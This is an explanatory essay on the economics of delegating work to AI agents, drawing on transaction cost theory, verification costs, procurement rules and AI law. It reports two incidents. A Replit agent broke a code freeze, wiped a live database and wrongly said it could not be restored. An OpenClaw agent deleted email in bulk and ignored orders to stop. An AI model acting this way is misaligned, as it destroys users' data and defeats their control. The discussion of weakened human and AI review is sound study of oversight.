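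It makes sense to write rules for the common exceptions and leave the rare ones, which include most of the truly unforeseen, to some other safeguard. Suppose a rule for the payroll agent costs £150 of a manager's time to write and test, and a wrong guess costs £100 to put right. If the agent would guess wrong every time without a rule, a rule for a situation that comes up every month saves £1,200 a year. A rule for one that comes up every five years saves £20 a year, and the factory will probably have replaced the bonus scheme before the rule pays for itself. Each new rule may also contradict an old one.

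### Having the agent stop and ask

An employee who doesn't know what to do asks someone. An agent can do the same, and the rule for when it should is simple to write down:

ask when p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss if that guess is wrong, and c is the cost of asking a question, including the delay. Suppose a question costs £10. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent has misread the layout of a payslip, and correcting the mistake costs £20, the expected loss is 40 pence and the agent should carry on. If there is the same chance that it has the wrong bank file, and sending that file would cost £50,000, the expected loss is £1,000 and it should ask.

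The agent has to estimate both p and L, and either estimate can be wrong. It may be confident in a mistaken guess, and it may not know that the factory's bank charges heavily to recall a payment. The cost c also varies. An agent that meets a doubtful case at two in the morning has to wait until nine for an answer, and loses much of the speed that made it attractive. The manager's attention is also limited, and someone who has approved forty harmless requests in a row is likely to approve the forty-first without reading it. The law requires a person to oversee some decisions, whatever the estimates.

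*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested how well agents judge when to ask for missing information. The researchers removed details from the descriptions of real software repair tasks and gave the models a simulated user who could supply them. The models struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but when they did ask, they got useful answers and did much better work. Developers have since released far stronger models, so the experiment is a better guide to the nature of the problem than to its present size.

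*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is Anthropic's analysis of how people work with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is encouraging because it means agents don't rely entirely on people to notice problems. But a count of questions doesn't show whether they came at the right moments. An agent could ask about ten trivial choices and fail to ask about the one that mattered. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic was studying its own product.

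Experienced users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, against about 20 per cent for new users, and they also interrupted it more often. They had moved towards something like the selective intervention that Williamson thought firms couldn't manage with people. This approach relies on users staying alert and on the agent asking questions.

### Allowing only what somebody can reverse

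The third response is to limit the loss when the agent guesses wrong, as it sometimes will. In the rule above, this lowers L and leaves p unchanged, which is useful because nobody has to know in advance what the surprise will be. The payroll agent may prepare the bank file but not send it, and may correct a copy of the wage records but not the original. If the bank holds payments for two days, the agent may even send the file, provided that someone checks it within that time.

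Farrag cites a 2025 survey in which 84 per cent of professional developers used AI tools or planned to. If routine work were what people hand to AI, programming should have been one of the last jobs to adopt it, because the trade study by Costinot and colleagues ranked software engineers who write operating systems as the least routine of all the occupations it covered. Part of the explanation is probably that programmers keep every earlier version of their code and can usually try a change before any customer sees it, so a bad guess often does little harm.

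Limiting an agent to reversible actions slows the work, because a person has to carry out what the agent drafts. It also rules out tasks that are irreversible in themselves, such as telling an employee that she has lost her job. Keeping copies and delaying payments costs money. Actions are also often less reversible than they seem. The factory can recover an overpayment from most workers, but perhaps not from one who has left and spent it. If the agent emails the whole wage list to every employee, the factory can apologize, but the employees will still know one another's wages.

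Anthropic estimated in the same 2026 study that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface looked irreversible, which suggests that mistakes in most present use can be undone. But at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would take four irreversible ones, and the share doesn't measure how much harm each could do.

### The database and the code freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies.

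A query had returned no data where the agent expected some, and its instructions didn't cover this. The sensible response was to report it. The freeze was quite clear about what to do next, so the failure was more a breach of the contract than a gap in it.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. An agent that misjudges L by treating a recoverable loss as permanent will at least ask too often, but it could equally well make the opposite mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases agents use during development from customers' live databases. This separation is a stronger safeguard than the instruction it supplements because it doesn't need the agent to understand or remember anything.

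### The inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar failure with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can handle their email and messages. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It had done this properly for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, it started deleting messages in bulk. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it.

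She blamed the size of the real inbox. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a task grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. Here the summary left out her instruction to wait. Liu counted this kind of loss as a cost of passing context along. The missing footnote about apprentices was another example, but in this case the agent lost the information while handing work to itself.

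Yue's instruction covered the situation that arose by telling the agent to ask her first, but it was lost when the conversation was summarized. A fuller specification would have made the conversation longer and the summary more necessary. Yue learned little from the agent's weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox, because that inbox was too small for the problem to arise.

Deleted email can often be recovered, since many services keep it for some weeks. But if she restored the messages in bulk, she would still have to sort out which ones she had meant to delete herself. If the agent had only been able to read messages and write suggestions, losing the instruction would have done no harm, though she would have had to do the deleting.

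## What happens when good work is hard to tell from bad?

Summer Yue could see her messages disappearing, so she knew at once that something had gone wrong. Many failures are harder to notice. A payslip with the wrong pension deduction looks like a correct one, and the worker may not find out until she retires. Measurement difficulty is how much time, effort or money it takes to tell good work from bad. When it is high, a job can be awkward to delegate even if many suppliers could do it and nothing unforeseen happens.

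### Two men loading a truck

In his 1985 book, Williamson divided transaction cost economics into a governance branch, which covers specificity and hold-up, and a measurement branch. An early work in the measurement branch, *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, describes two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can weigh what the pair load in a day, but no one can tell from the total how much of the lifting each man did. A man who slacks off spares himself effort and bears only part of the lost output, so both have a reason to slack.

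Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one person specialise in watching the others. She keeps whatever money is left after the others have been paid, which gives her a reason to watch carefully. Alchian and Demsetz thought this was essentially what the owner of a firm does, and they rejected Coase's idea that an employer has a special kind of authority. In their view, an employer who tells a typist which letter to type is like a shopper who tells a grocer which tin to sell, because either side can end the arrangement.

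Yoram Barzel applied similar reasoning to goods in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982). Shoppers who pick through a heap of fruit for the best pieces spend time without adding any good fruit to the heap. Sellers can save them the trouble with a brand name or a guarantee. Barzel also expected goods to change owners at the points in production where they are easy to measure. Where measuring is hard, the same firm tends to carry out the next step too, and to pay its workers for their time instead of their output.

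The two branches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same job. Suppose a factory has an ordinary wage system that fifty payroll companies could take over next month. None of them could exploit the factory's dependence on it, so the specificity argument favors outsourcing. But if nobody at the factory can tell whether a deduction is right, switching companies doesn't help, because the factory can't tell whether the new one is any better. Doing payroll in-house doesn't make the payslips easier to judge, but it lets a manager watch how the clerk works, and a salaried clerk gains less than a company would from skipping a check.

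### Rewarding what somebody can count

A factory that can measure part of a job may be tempted to pay for that part. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this can backfire in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker with two tasks earns

pay = a + b₁ × (measured result of task 1) + b₂ × (measured result of task 2)

where a is a fixed salary. The worker moves her time towards whichever task pays more for the next hour, so both tasks get attention only if that hour is worth the same to her on each.

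Suppose a payroll clerk prepares payslips and also checks them, and the factory can count the payslips but not the checks. On a fixed salary she divides her time sensibly between the two, since she takes some pride in the work and gains nothing by hurrying. If the factory starts paying her £1 for each payslip and she can prepare twelve an hour, every hour she spends checking costs her £12 in lost pay, so she checks less and produces more payslips with more mistakes in them.

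Since nobody can measure the checking, its bonus rate, b₂, has to be zero. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best bonus rate for the measured task, b₁, may then be zero as well, if the two tasks compete for the worker's attention and she would do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus. Their best-known example is teachers, who may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores. Tadelis and Williamson defended weak incentives inside firms, arguing that they make people more willing to adapt. The difficulty of measuring some work is another reason for weak incentives, and it applies even when nothing needs to change.

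*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, concerns savings that a contract can't forbid. A private company running a prison can hire cheaper guards or train them less. It controls the prison, so it needs nobody's permission, and it keeps the money it saves. Violence may rise, but the company loses little money as a result, because no contract can fully define a well-run prison. A public manager would need approval for the same cuts and would keep little of the savings, so he has less reason to look for them. That also gives him less reason to look for harmless savings or better methods.

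In an invented example, a prison company saves £400,000 a year by halving its guards' training, but the extra violence does £700,000 of harm to prisoners and staff, a net loss of £300,000. Hart and colleagues concluded that the case for public provision is strongest where cost cuts can badly damage quality that nobody can write into a contract. It is weaker where new ideas for improving quality matter a lot, or where political patronage and powerful unions are a serious problem inside the government. They had little evidence on how private and public prisons compared, and a government can protect some quality by specifying the number of guards in the contract. But their argument counts harm to people who didn't choose the arrangement, which most of transaction cost economics leaves out.

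### Sales staff, city services and trucks

In *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985), Erin Anderson tested the measurement branch on sales forces. Makers of electronic components can employ their own salespeople or pay independent representatives, who usually work on commission and carry several makers' products. Anderson surveyed 159 sales territories belonging to 13 companies. Employees were more common where managers found it hard to judge a seller's performance, for instance when sales figures were a poor guide to what one person had contributed. Asset specificity mattered less. The sales managers supplied the ratings, so the results may have the same bias as Masten's aerospace study.

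Levin and Tadelis (2007), in *Contracting for Government Services*, studied a much larger set of choices. A city that wants tidy parks can employ gardeners for forty hours a week and direct them as it goes, or it can pay a firm to keep the weeds below an agreed number per square yard. In their model,

quality = (basic productivity + effort) × time

A city can easily specify and check a worker's hours, but a worker who only has to put in the hours makes no extra effort. A firm that has to meet a standard does make an effort, but then the city has to write, monitor and adjust the standard. If the city cares only about the service it receives, the best contract specifies either hours or a standard, but not both. Levin and Tadelis treat contracts for hours as in-house work and contracts for a standard as outsourcing.

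Levin and Tadelis's data covered 1,043 American cities and 41,227 combinations of a city and a service. City employees alone provided 60 per cent of these, private contractors provided at least part of 20 per cent, and other public agencies provided 12 per cent. Levin and Tadelis also had twenty-three city managers rate thirty services on how hard it would be to measure performance, how unpredictable the requirements were, and how easily a contractor could take advantage of the city's dependence on it. A service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for was 8 percentage points less likely to be provided privately, a fall of about 40 per cent. Cities were also less likely to privatise services whose quality residents noticed most.

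In this study, a small group of managers rated the services for all the cities, so a city's own choice was unlikely to influence its ratings. But the three ratings were so closely correlated that Levin and Tadelis couldn't isolate the effect of measurement. Politics also had some effect, since cities with an appointed manager contracted out slightly more than cities with an elected mayor. Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson (2019) reviewed the wider literature in *Outsourcing Public Services* and noted that researchers have had trouble finding general causes of government outsourcing. Patronage and ideology are among the rival explanations.

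These studies compare jobs that were always easy to measure with jobs that were always hard to. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied what happened when measuring became cheaper, as computers spread through American trucks between 1987 and 1997. The simpler computers recorded how a driver treated the truck, including speed and idling. The more advanced ones also showed dispatchers where the truck was and let them exchange messages with the driver.

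A driver who owns his truck has good reason to treat it gently because he pays for the repairs. A company that owns the truck used to have no easy way of knowing how its drivers drove. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), Baker and Hubbard found that drivers owned fewer of the trucks after on-board computers began recording their driving, especially on long hauls, where companies had the most driving to monitor. In *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), they found that recording drivers' conduct led firms with goods to move to use their own fleets more, while better dispatching led them to hire outside carriers more. Carriers can use better dispatching to fill trucks that would otherwise return empty.

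So cheaper measurement can favour either making or buying, depending on what it measures. An AI agent's software can log every step it takes, much like a truck's trip recorder. A factory that runs its own payroll agent can read the log, while an outside payroll company may not share one, which would favour making. But a trip recorder reduces a day's driving to a few numbers that anyone can read, whereas the log of one payroll run may fill hundreds of pages, and someone who understands payroll has to judge whether the steps made sense.

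### Is doing getting cheaper faster than checking?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this problem. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. For each task they write down two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

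cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

If computing power doubles, the cost to automate halves. The cost to verify doesn't depend on computing power. It falls only if experts become cheaper or more experienced, or if mistakes are found sooner. Even then, more experience may not lower the cost. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each check costs about 40 per cent more.

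Catalini and colleagues call a task cheap to automate if a machine does it for less than a person's wage, and cheap to verify if checking it costs less than the firm is willing to spend. This gives them four zones. The payroll examples are added here:

| | Cheap to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: standard monthly wages | Runaway Risk Zone: pension advice that proves wrong in twenty years |
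| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: calming a worker after a late payment | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing a bonus scheme that keeps people loyal |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues expect the upper right corner to fill up, because firms will use agents there without affordable checks. They also expect checking to become more expensive over time, since experts learn their trade by doing the routine work that agents take over. In the simplified version of the model, experience settles at

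experience = (time spent on routine work + time spent on practice) ÷ rate of forgetting

Suppose junior clerks spend half their time on routine payroll, do no separate practice, and forget a tenth of what they know each year. Their experience settles at 5. If agents cut routine payroll to a fifth of the clerks' time, their experience settles at 2, and every check costs two and a half times as much.

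Whether a task counts as "safe" in the table depends on what the firm is willing to spend, and a factory may reasonably, from its own point of view, spend little on catching errors that mostly hurt its workers. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm. The formula for verification also has a weakness, because it multiplies the expert's wage by the whole delay, on the argument that the expert remains responsible until the truth comes out. The risk of vouching for a result depends on how much is at stake, not on the hourly wage, so a trivial error carries little risk for the expert even if it takes ten years to surface.

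The gap between the two costs follows from how Catalini and colleagues wrote the formulas, and they didn't measure either cost. Software development is the best place to look for evidence because agents are cheap there and programmers already record who checked what.

### When a company doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code.

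The company almost reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes among developers whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started, then kept growing with use. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. By the end, AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

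Reviewing didn't speed up to match, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging, though they may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't capture.

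Catalini and colleagues' theory would predict this. The quality figures are harder to interpret. The company didn't reverse or repair a larger share of its changes than before, perhaps because many of the old reviews had been unnecessary or the automated ones were good enough. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and code from the last months of the study had little time to fail. He and colleagues also describe the company as an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on its use, so their results are more like an upper bound than an average.

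*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. Review rates fell most clearly among developers who ran fleets of agents, from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. So the decline in checking may come less from AI-written code as such than from a few people who produce a great deal of it.

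### Letting software do the checking

If AI also made work easier to check, the gap might close by itself. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports a test of how much of an AI tool's output a regulated firm would have to review to keep errors under a fixed limit. With a plain tool, the firm had to review everything because a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49 per cent, and errors in the unreviewed output stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. When the tool also checked its own work, the share fell to 44 per cent, but this took 2.3 times as long and was the only arrangement that broke the limit.

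Mathematics has seen a similar gain. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI checker that lists the possible errors in a proof, then tests repeatedly whether each one is real. Compared with a vote among AI checkers, it cut the number of wrong solutions that experts had to read by 46 per cent on average, while wrongly rejecting about one valid solution in twenty. The formula that Catalini and colleagues start from does not allow for this fall in verification cost. But if the cost of doing the work halves every year, halving the cost of checking once offsets only one year of that decline.

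Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, but call the result an illusion. They worry that the checker and the agent have similar blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of payslips wrong and the checker misses a tenth of wrong payslips in general. If the agent's mistakes are typical, 0.1 per cent of all payslips are wrong and get past the checker. If they are the kind the checker tends to overlook, and it misses eight in ten, the figure is 0.8 per cent, and the factory will probably believe it is safer than it is.

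It is uncertain how large the overlap is in practice. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave two agent-written papers to several AI reviewing tools, which rejected both. Human experts rejected them too. Because both papers were poor, the researchers couldn't tell whether the tools recognise quality or reject everything. The agent's reviews of its own work included the flaws the experts considered most damning, but the agent gave them no more weight than its many minor complaints.

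Human checks are also imperfect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a second check of 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful. Under the second check's stricter guidelines, 8 were failures. Some of the difference may come from the guidelines rather than carelessness, but people can disagree about whether the same result is good.

Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought that using AI to review code improved quality and speed, but those who used it had as much difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews as those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest load may be the most likely to use AI. The same paper quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code.

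*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides the human effort in a task into deciding what the result should be and checking whether the machine delivered it. Even a perfect automatic check removes only the effort of checking. For an unusual job, such as designing a new bonus scheme, most of the effort may go into deciding what would count as a good scheme.

### Why a worker may check less than the employer wants

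People who check an agent's work also decide how carefully to check it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites laboratory evidence suggesting that people check an AI system's output more closely when checking takes less effort or when they are more aware of the consequences of an error. The paper acknowledges that nearly all the evidence on human oversight predates agents that can work alone for long periods, so that evidence may understate the problem.

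Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this decision mathematically. A clerk chooses how likely she is to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. When she hands it over,

chance of success = pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ × p_w

where pₐ is the AI's chance of getting the task right, p_w is hers, and φ is the share of the AI's errors that she catches. More effort raises φ, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. She weighs her gain from success and her loss from failure against the effort. Her employer has more to gain and lose, and bears only part of the cost of her effort.

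For any given level of checking, her payoff changes in a straight line as she hands over more of the work. Unless that line is flat, she does best by either doing everything herself or handing everything over, and a very small difference in skill can switch her best choice from one to the other.

In an example using Huang and colleagues' own illustrative values, the AI gets 65 per cent of tasks right and the clerk 75 per cent. She gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 and loses 12 and bears 30 per cent of the cost of her effort. Suppose doing the task costs her 1.2 points and the most thorough possible check costs 1 point. With the same effort, clerk A would catch 24.5 per cent of the AI's errors and clerk B 25.9 per cent.

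| Payoff in points | Clerk does the task | Clerk hands it over and checks as much as suits her |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Clerk B | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| Clerk B's employer | 7.14 | 6.45 |

Clerk A does all the work herself, and clerk B hands all of it to the AI. Clerk B's success rate falls from 75 to 72 per cent, so the slightly better checker now produces worse results. With these numbers, the employer gains from delegation only when a clerk catches more than about 37 per cent of the AI's errors. Clerks with catch rates from clerk B's up to that level delegate more than the employer would want, although none of them is lazy or has miscalculated.

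A better AI system can make this worse. Suppose a clerk can't spot the AI's errors at all. When the AI gets 65 per cent right, she does the work herself and gets 75 per cent right. If the AI improves to 68 per cent, she is better off handing everything over, and the success rate drops to 68 per cent.

The switch is sudden partly because the model is simple. Huang and colleagues show that if delegation becomes steadily more costly for the worker as she hands over more work, she shifts gradually instead of jumping, though some workers still delegate too much. They also show how an organisation could estimate the model's values from real data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician fully matched the experts' diagnosis on 45 per cent of cases when working alone and on 39 per cent with the AI's help, which took about a third less time. The AI alone matched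 it on 37 per cent. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test, and one person reading 38 cases couldn't support more.

They suggest that employers reward checking directly when they can see it. This would help, but employers can seldom see the checking itself, which brings back Holmström and Milgrom's problem. If a factory pays a clerk for the minutes she keeps each payslip open on her screen, she has a reason to keep payslips open whether or not she reads them. The approvals without comment that He and colleagues found could be an example of the same problem, since the company's records show that a review took place but not how carefully anyone read the code.

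### Paying only for results

A buyer who can't judge the work may still be able to judge its outcome. An AI vendor usually charges a subscription or a fee for computing, so in the short run it earns the same whether the payslips are right or wrong. Some vendors charge for results instead. When the software company Intercom launched its customer service agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved and nothing for those the agent passed to a person.

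Catalini and colleagues expect this to spread. They argue that if anyone can rent a capable agent, vendors will compete on their ability to guarantee the outcome and cover the cost of failures. A vendor would then need enough capital to pay for mistakes and good enough records to know how often they happen. The paper offers no price data to support this prediction.

Withholding the fee doesn't protect a buyer much by itself. Suppose a vendor charges £2 for each correct payslip, and the agent gets 6 of the factory's 200 payslips wrong. The vendor loses £12 in fees. If each mistake costs £100 to put right, the factory and its workers lose £600. To give the vendor enough reason to prevent mistakes, the contract would also have to make it pay about £100 for each one.

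Even that assumes somebody finds every mistake. Underpaid workers tend to complain, while overpaid workers have less reason to. If the factory learns of only half the mistakes, the penalty has to be £200 for each one it finds, or the vendor bears only half the cost. The vendor would also gain more from preventing underpayments than overpayments, because it pays only for the mistakes people report.

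How the contract defines a result matters just as much. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer said the answer had helped, but also if the customer left without asking for more help. Someone who gave up in frustration could therefore count as a success. Under this contract, a vendor earns more if its agent is good at ending conversations, whether or not it solves problems, though customers who gave up may complain elsewhere and hurt the vendor's reputation.

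## Which work stays with people even when others could do it more cheaply?

Paying a supplier by results works where money can make up for a failure. A payroll vendor can pay £100 to correct a wrong payslip, but a refund can't repair the damage if a company negotiating a border treaty secretly favours the other side. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, Williamson (1999) asked why governments rely so heavily on public offices that are widely believed to be inefficient.

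### Probity

Williamson concentrated on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson had called sovereign transactions, and took foreign affairs as his example. Diplomats learn plenty that is useless in other jobs, but Williamson worried less about hold-up than about a lack of probity. Probity means loyalty and rectitude in carrying out a mission. A diplomat has to report faithfully to the president, deal honestly with foreign governments, and put the mission ahead of her own office's convenience.

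Suppose a state paid a private firm to run its embassies, with a bonus for every treaty. The firm would have a reason to push for bad treaties and send home reports that made them look good. Even without the bonus, it could take on another government as a client. The state could forbid all this in the contract, but it might not find out about a slanted report for years, if ever.

A public bureau removes most of the reasons to be disloyal. Nobody in a foreign ministry gets rich by closing deals or cutting costs. Career staff have secure jobs, so they can risk giving unwelcome advice, and the president can dismiss the people at the top. Such a bureau is slow and expensive, but Williamson thought it was worth the expense where disloyalty would do great damage. He considered it better suited to this kind of work than even a closely regulated private contractor.

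Williamson kept the argument narrow. He recommended public bureaus only "when all else fails", after markets, long contracts, firms and regulation. Dagdeviren and Robertson, who examined the role of private companies in water and sanitation, object that this advice rests on an underdeveloped theory and would limit public provision to cases like foreign affairs, where a breach of loyalty can amount to treason. Probity is also harder to measure than the distance between a mine and a power plant, so an economist could invoke it after the fact to explain almost any public service. Williamson tried to rule out that kind of explanation by naming his predictors in advance.

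Williamson was writing about human officials, so applying probity to AI agents is an inference. An agent resembles a good civil servant in that it earns no bonus and can leave a full log, but it has no career to lose and no court can try it for treason. The vendor shapes its behavior through training and can change that behavior in an update. A foreign ministry that let an agent negotiate would therefore rely on the vendor's probity as well as its own staff's. The ministry might sensibly keep the work with its diplomats even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

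### What American officials may not contract out

A rule in US procurement law resembles Williamson's argument. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, applied that definition across the civilian agencies in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) and added 24 examples, including combat, criminal investigation and the conduct of foreign relations. The office warned that contractors may have motives other than the public interest, and that the controls on federal employees may not apply to them.

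Most of the examples reserve a decision and leave much of the work leading up to it open to contractors:

| Only a federal employee may | A contractor may |
|---|---|
| Decide that a price is fair and award the contract | Research the market and draft the memo on price negotiations |
| Decide what a regulation contains | Analyse the options and draft documents |
| Approve the answer to a freedom of information request | Prepare the answer, unless a member of Congress or an auditor is asking |
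| Control and pay out public money | Carry out routine checks of invoices |

For work that isn't on the list, the policy letter reserves a task that meets either of two tests. A task meets the first if it uses the government's sovereign powers, as arresting someone does. It meets the second, which concerns discretion, if the person doing it commits the government to one of several possible courses, unless existing rules already set the range of acceptable choices and an official can review the result. A contractor may therefore buy supplies at prices within a range the agency has set, but may not decide what the agency needs.

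The discretion test depends on how complete the instructions are. The policy letter gives the example of guarding a site in a volatile, dangerous place. If the responsible official can't foresee what may happen or specify what the guards may do, the job may have to stay with federal employees. Transaction cost economics would also favour hierarchy here. Closer supervision is the usual remedy for a loose contract, but American procurement rules limit it. If an agency would have to supervise the contractor's staff so closely that they effectively became its employees, it shouldn't contract out the work.

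The letter also covers contractors who only advise. A contractor may not do work so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision. To prevent this, an agency needs enough trained staff to judge the work independently and has to consider whether they'll have time.

It's unclear how well agencies have kept to the rule. In March 2009 President Obama wrote that the line around reserved work had become blurred and that contractors might have ended up doing some of it. In 2010 the procurement office asked agencies to review their contracts for advisory and professional services, after several reports warned that agencies might lose control of their own operations. Roughly 30,000 people sent a form letter asking the office to reserve more work, while about 240 sent one that warned against discouraging the use of contractors.

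Nobody can use the policy letter to challenge an agency in court. The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that even a court ruling that a function is inherently governmental under the Constitution wouldn't necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out. The Department of Energy also removed the example about representing the government before courts and tribunals when it passed the list on to its contracting staff, because of a question about contractors' attorneys (*Policy Flash 2015-31*, 2015). A rule that relies on agencies to restrain themselves is probably weakest at agencies that are short of staff, since they have the most to gain from a contractor and the fewest people to supervise one.

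### Who does the work and who answers for it

A private firm must answer for what it does, even though it has no sovereign powers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) write in *Redrawing the AI Map* that AI agents make it easier to separate doing work from answering for it. They distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit. An agent can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary.

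Some software companies are already dropping their user interfaces, which the industry calls "going headless". A factory's payroll manager could then type "run this month's payroll" into a general-purpose assistant, which would connect to the payroll company's software, the time clocks and the bank. The payroll company would no longer deal with her directly. If thirty apprentices received the wrong pay, the factory would still owe them the right amount, whichever system had made the mistake.

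Hydari and Muzaffar expect a firm's ability to hand over accountability along with a task to depend on the cost of verifying the work and on how far a warranty, insurance or professional certification can transfer responsibility. A firm can buy the copying of figures from invoices as a separate component because the work is easy to check and a vendor can guarantee it. An auditor can't transfer responsibility for an audit opinion in this way, even if software does most of the reading. Either high verification costs or responsibility that can't be transferred is enough to keep the accountable part of the work together. Firms can still split a job, as when a law firm lets an agent sort documents and write first drafts while its own lawyers control what goes to the court. American procurement rules similarly assess the activities within a function one at a time.

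To stay accountable for a result, a firm has to be able to defend it afterwards. With ordinary payroll software, the factory can usually show how it reached a figure by running the same data through the same program again. An agent may take different steps each time, so a second run proves little about the first. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore argue that the firm needs evidence of the agent's steps as well as its output, including which tools it called and what choices it made. For a disputed payslip, the factory would need the hours and the version of the bonus scheme that the agent used, the agent's instructions, the model's version, and a record of each tool call and its result. It would also need to know who approved the payslip and what information that person had at the time.

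Instructions are easy to lose track of. Suppose the payroll manager tells the agent to ignore lateness of under ten minutes, a colleague later changes this to five, and nobody keeps the old wording. If a worker then complains about a deduction made in March, the factory can't say which rule applied. Hydari and Muzaffar call the buildup of such rules, with no owner, history or tests, "rule debt". Software with a proper approval process used to prevent much of this without anyone noticing.

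They illustrate a theory but do not test it, and firms may find responsibility easier to transfer than expected if insurers learn to price agents' mistakes. Good records let a firm explain an error and find others like it, but they cannot prevent an error unless somebody reads them before the money goes out.

### What the law requires people to do

Several laws now limit how far an organisation can leave decisions to software. The three main ones for this question are at different stages:

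| Law | Who has to comply | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data to make serious decisions about people | Has applied since May 2018 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products |
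| California's SB 947 | Employers in the state, including public ones | Signed on 30 September 2026, starts on 1 July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if these have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the decision.

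An organisation can't avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions (Article 22) just by putting a person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. European data protection authorities also want the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would make the exception for contracts easier to use, but it has no effect until the Parliament and the member states agree to it.

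Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it doesn't reserve any decision for a person. People must be able to do several things, including understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

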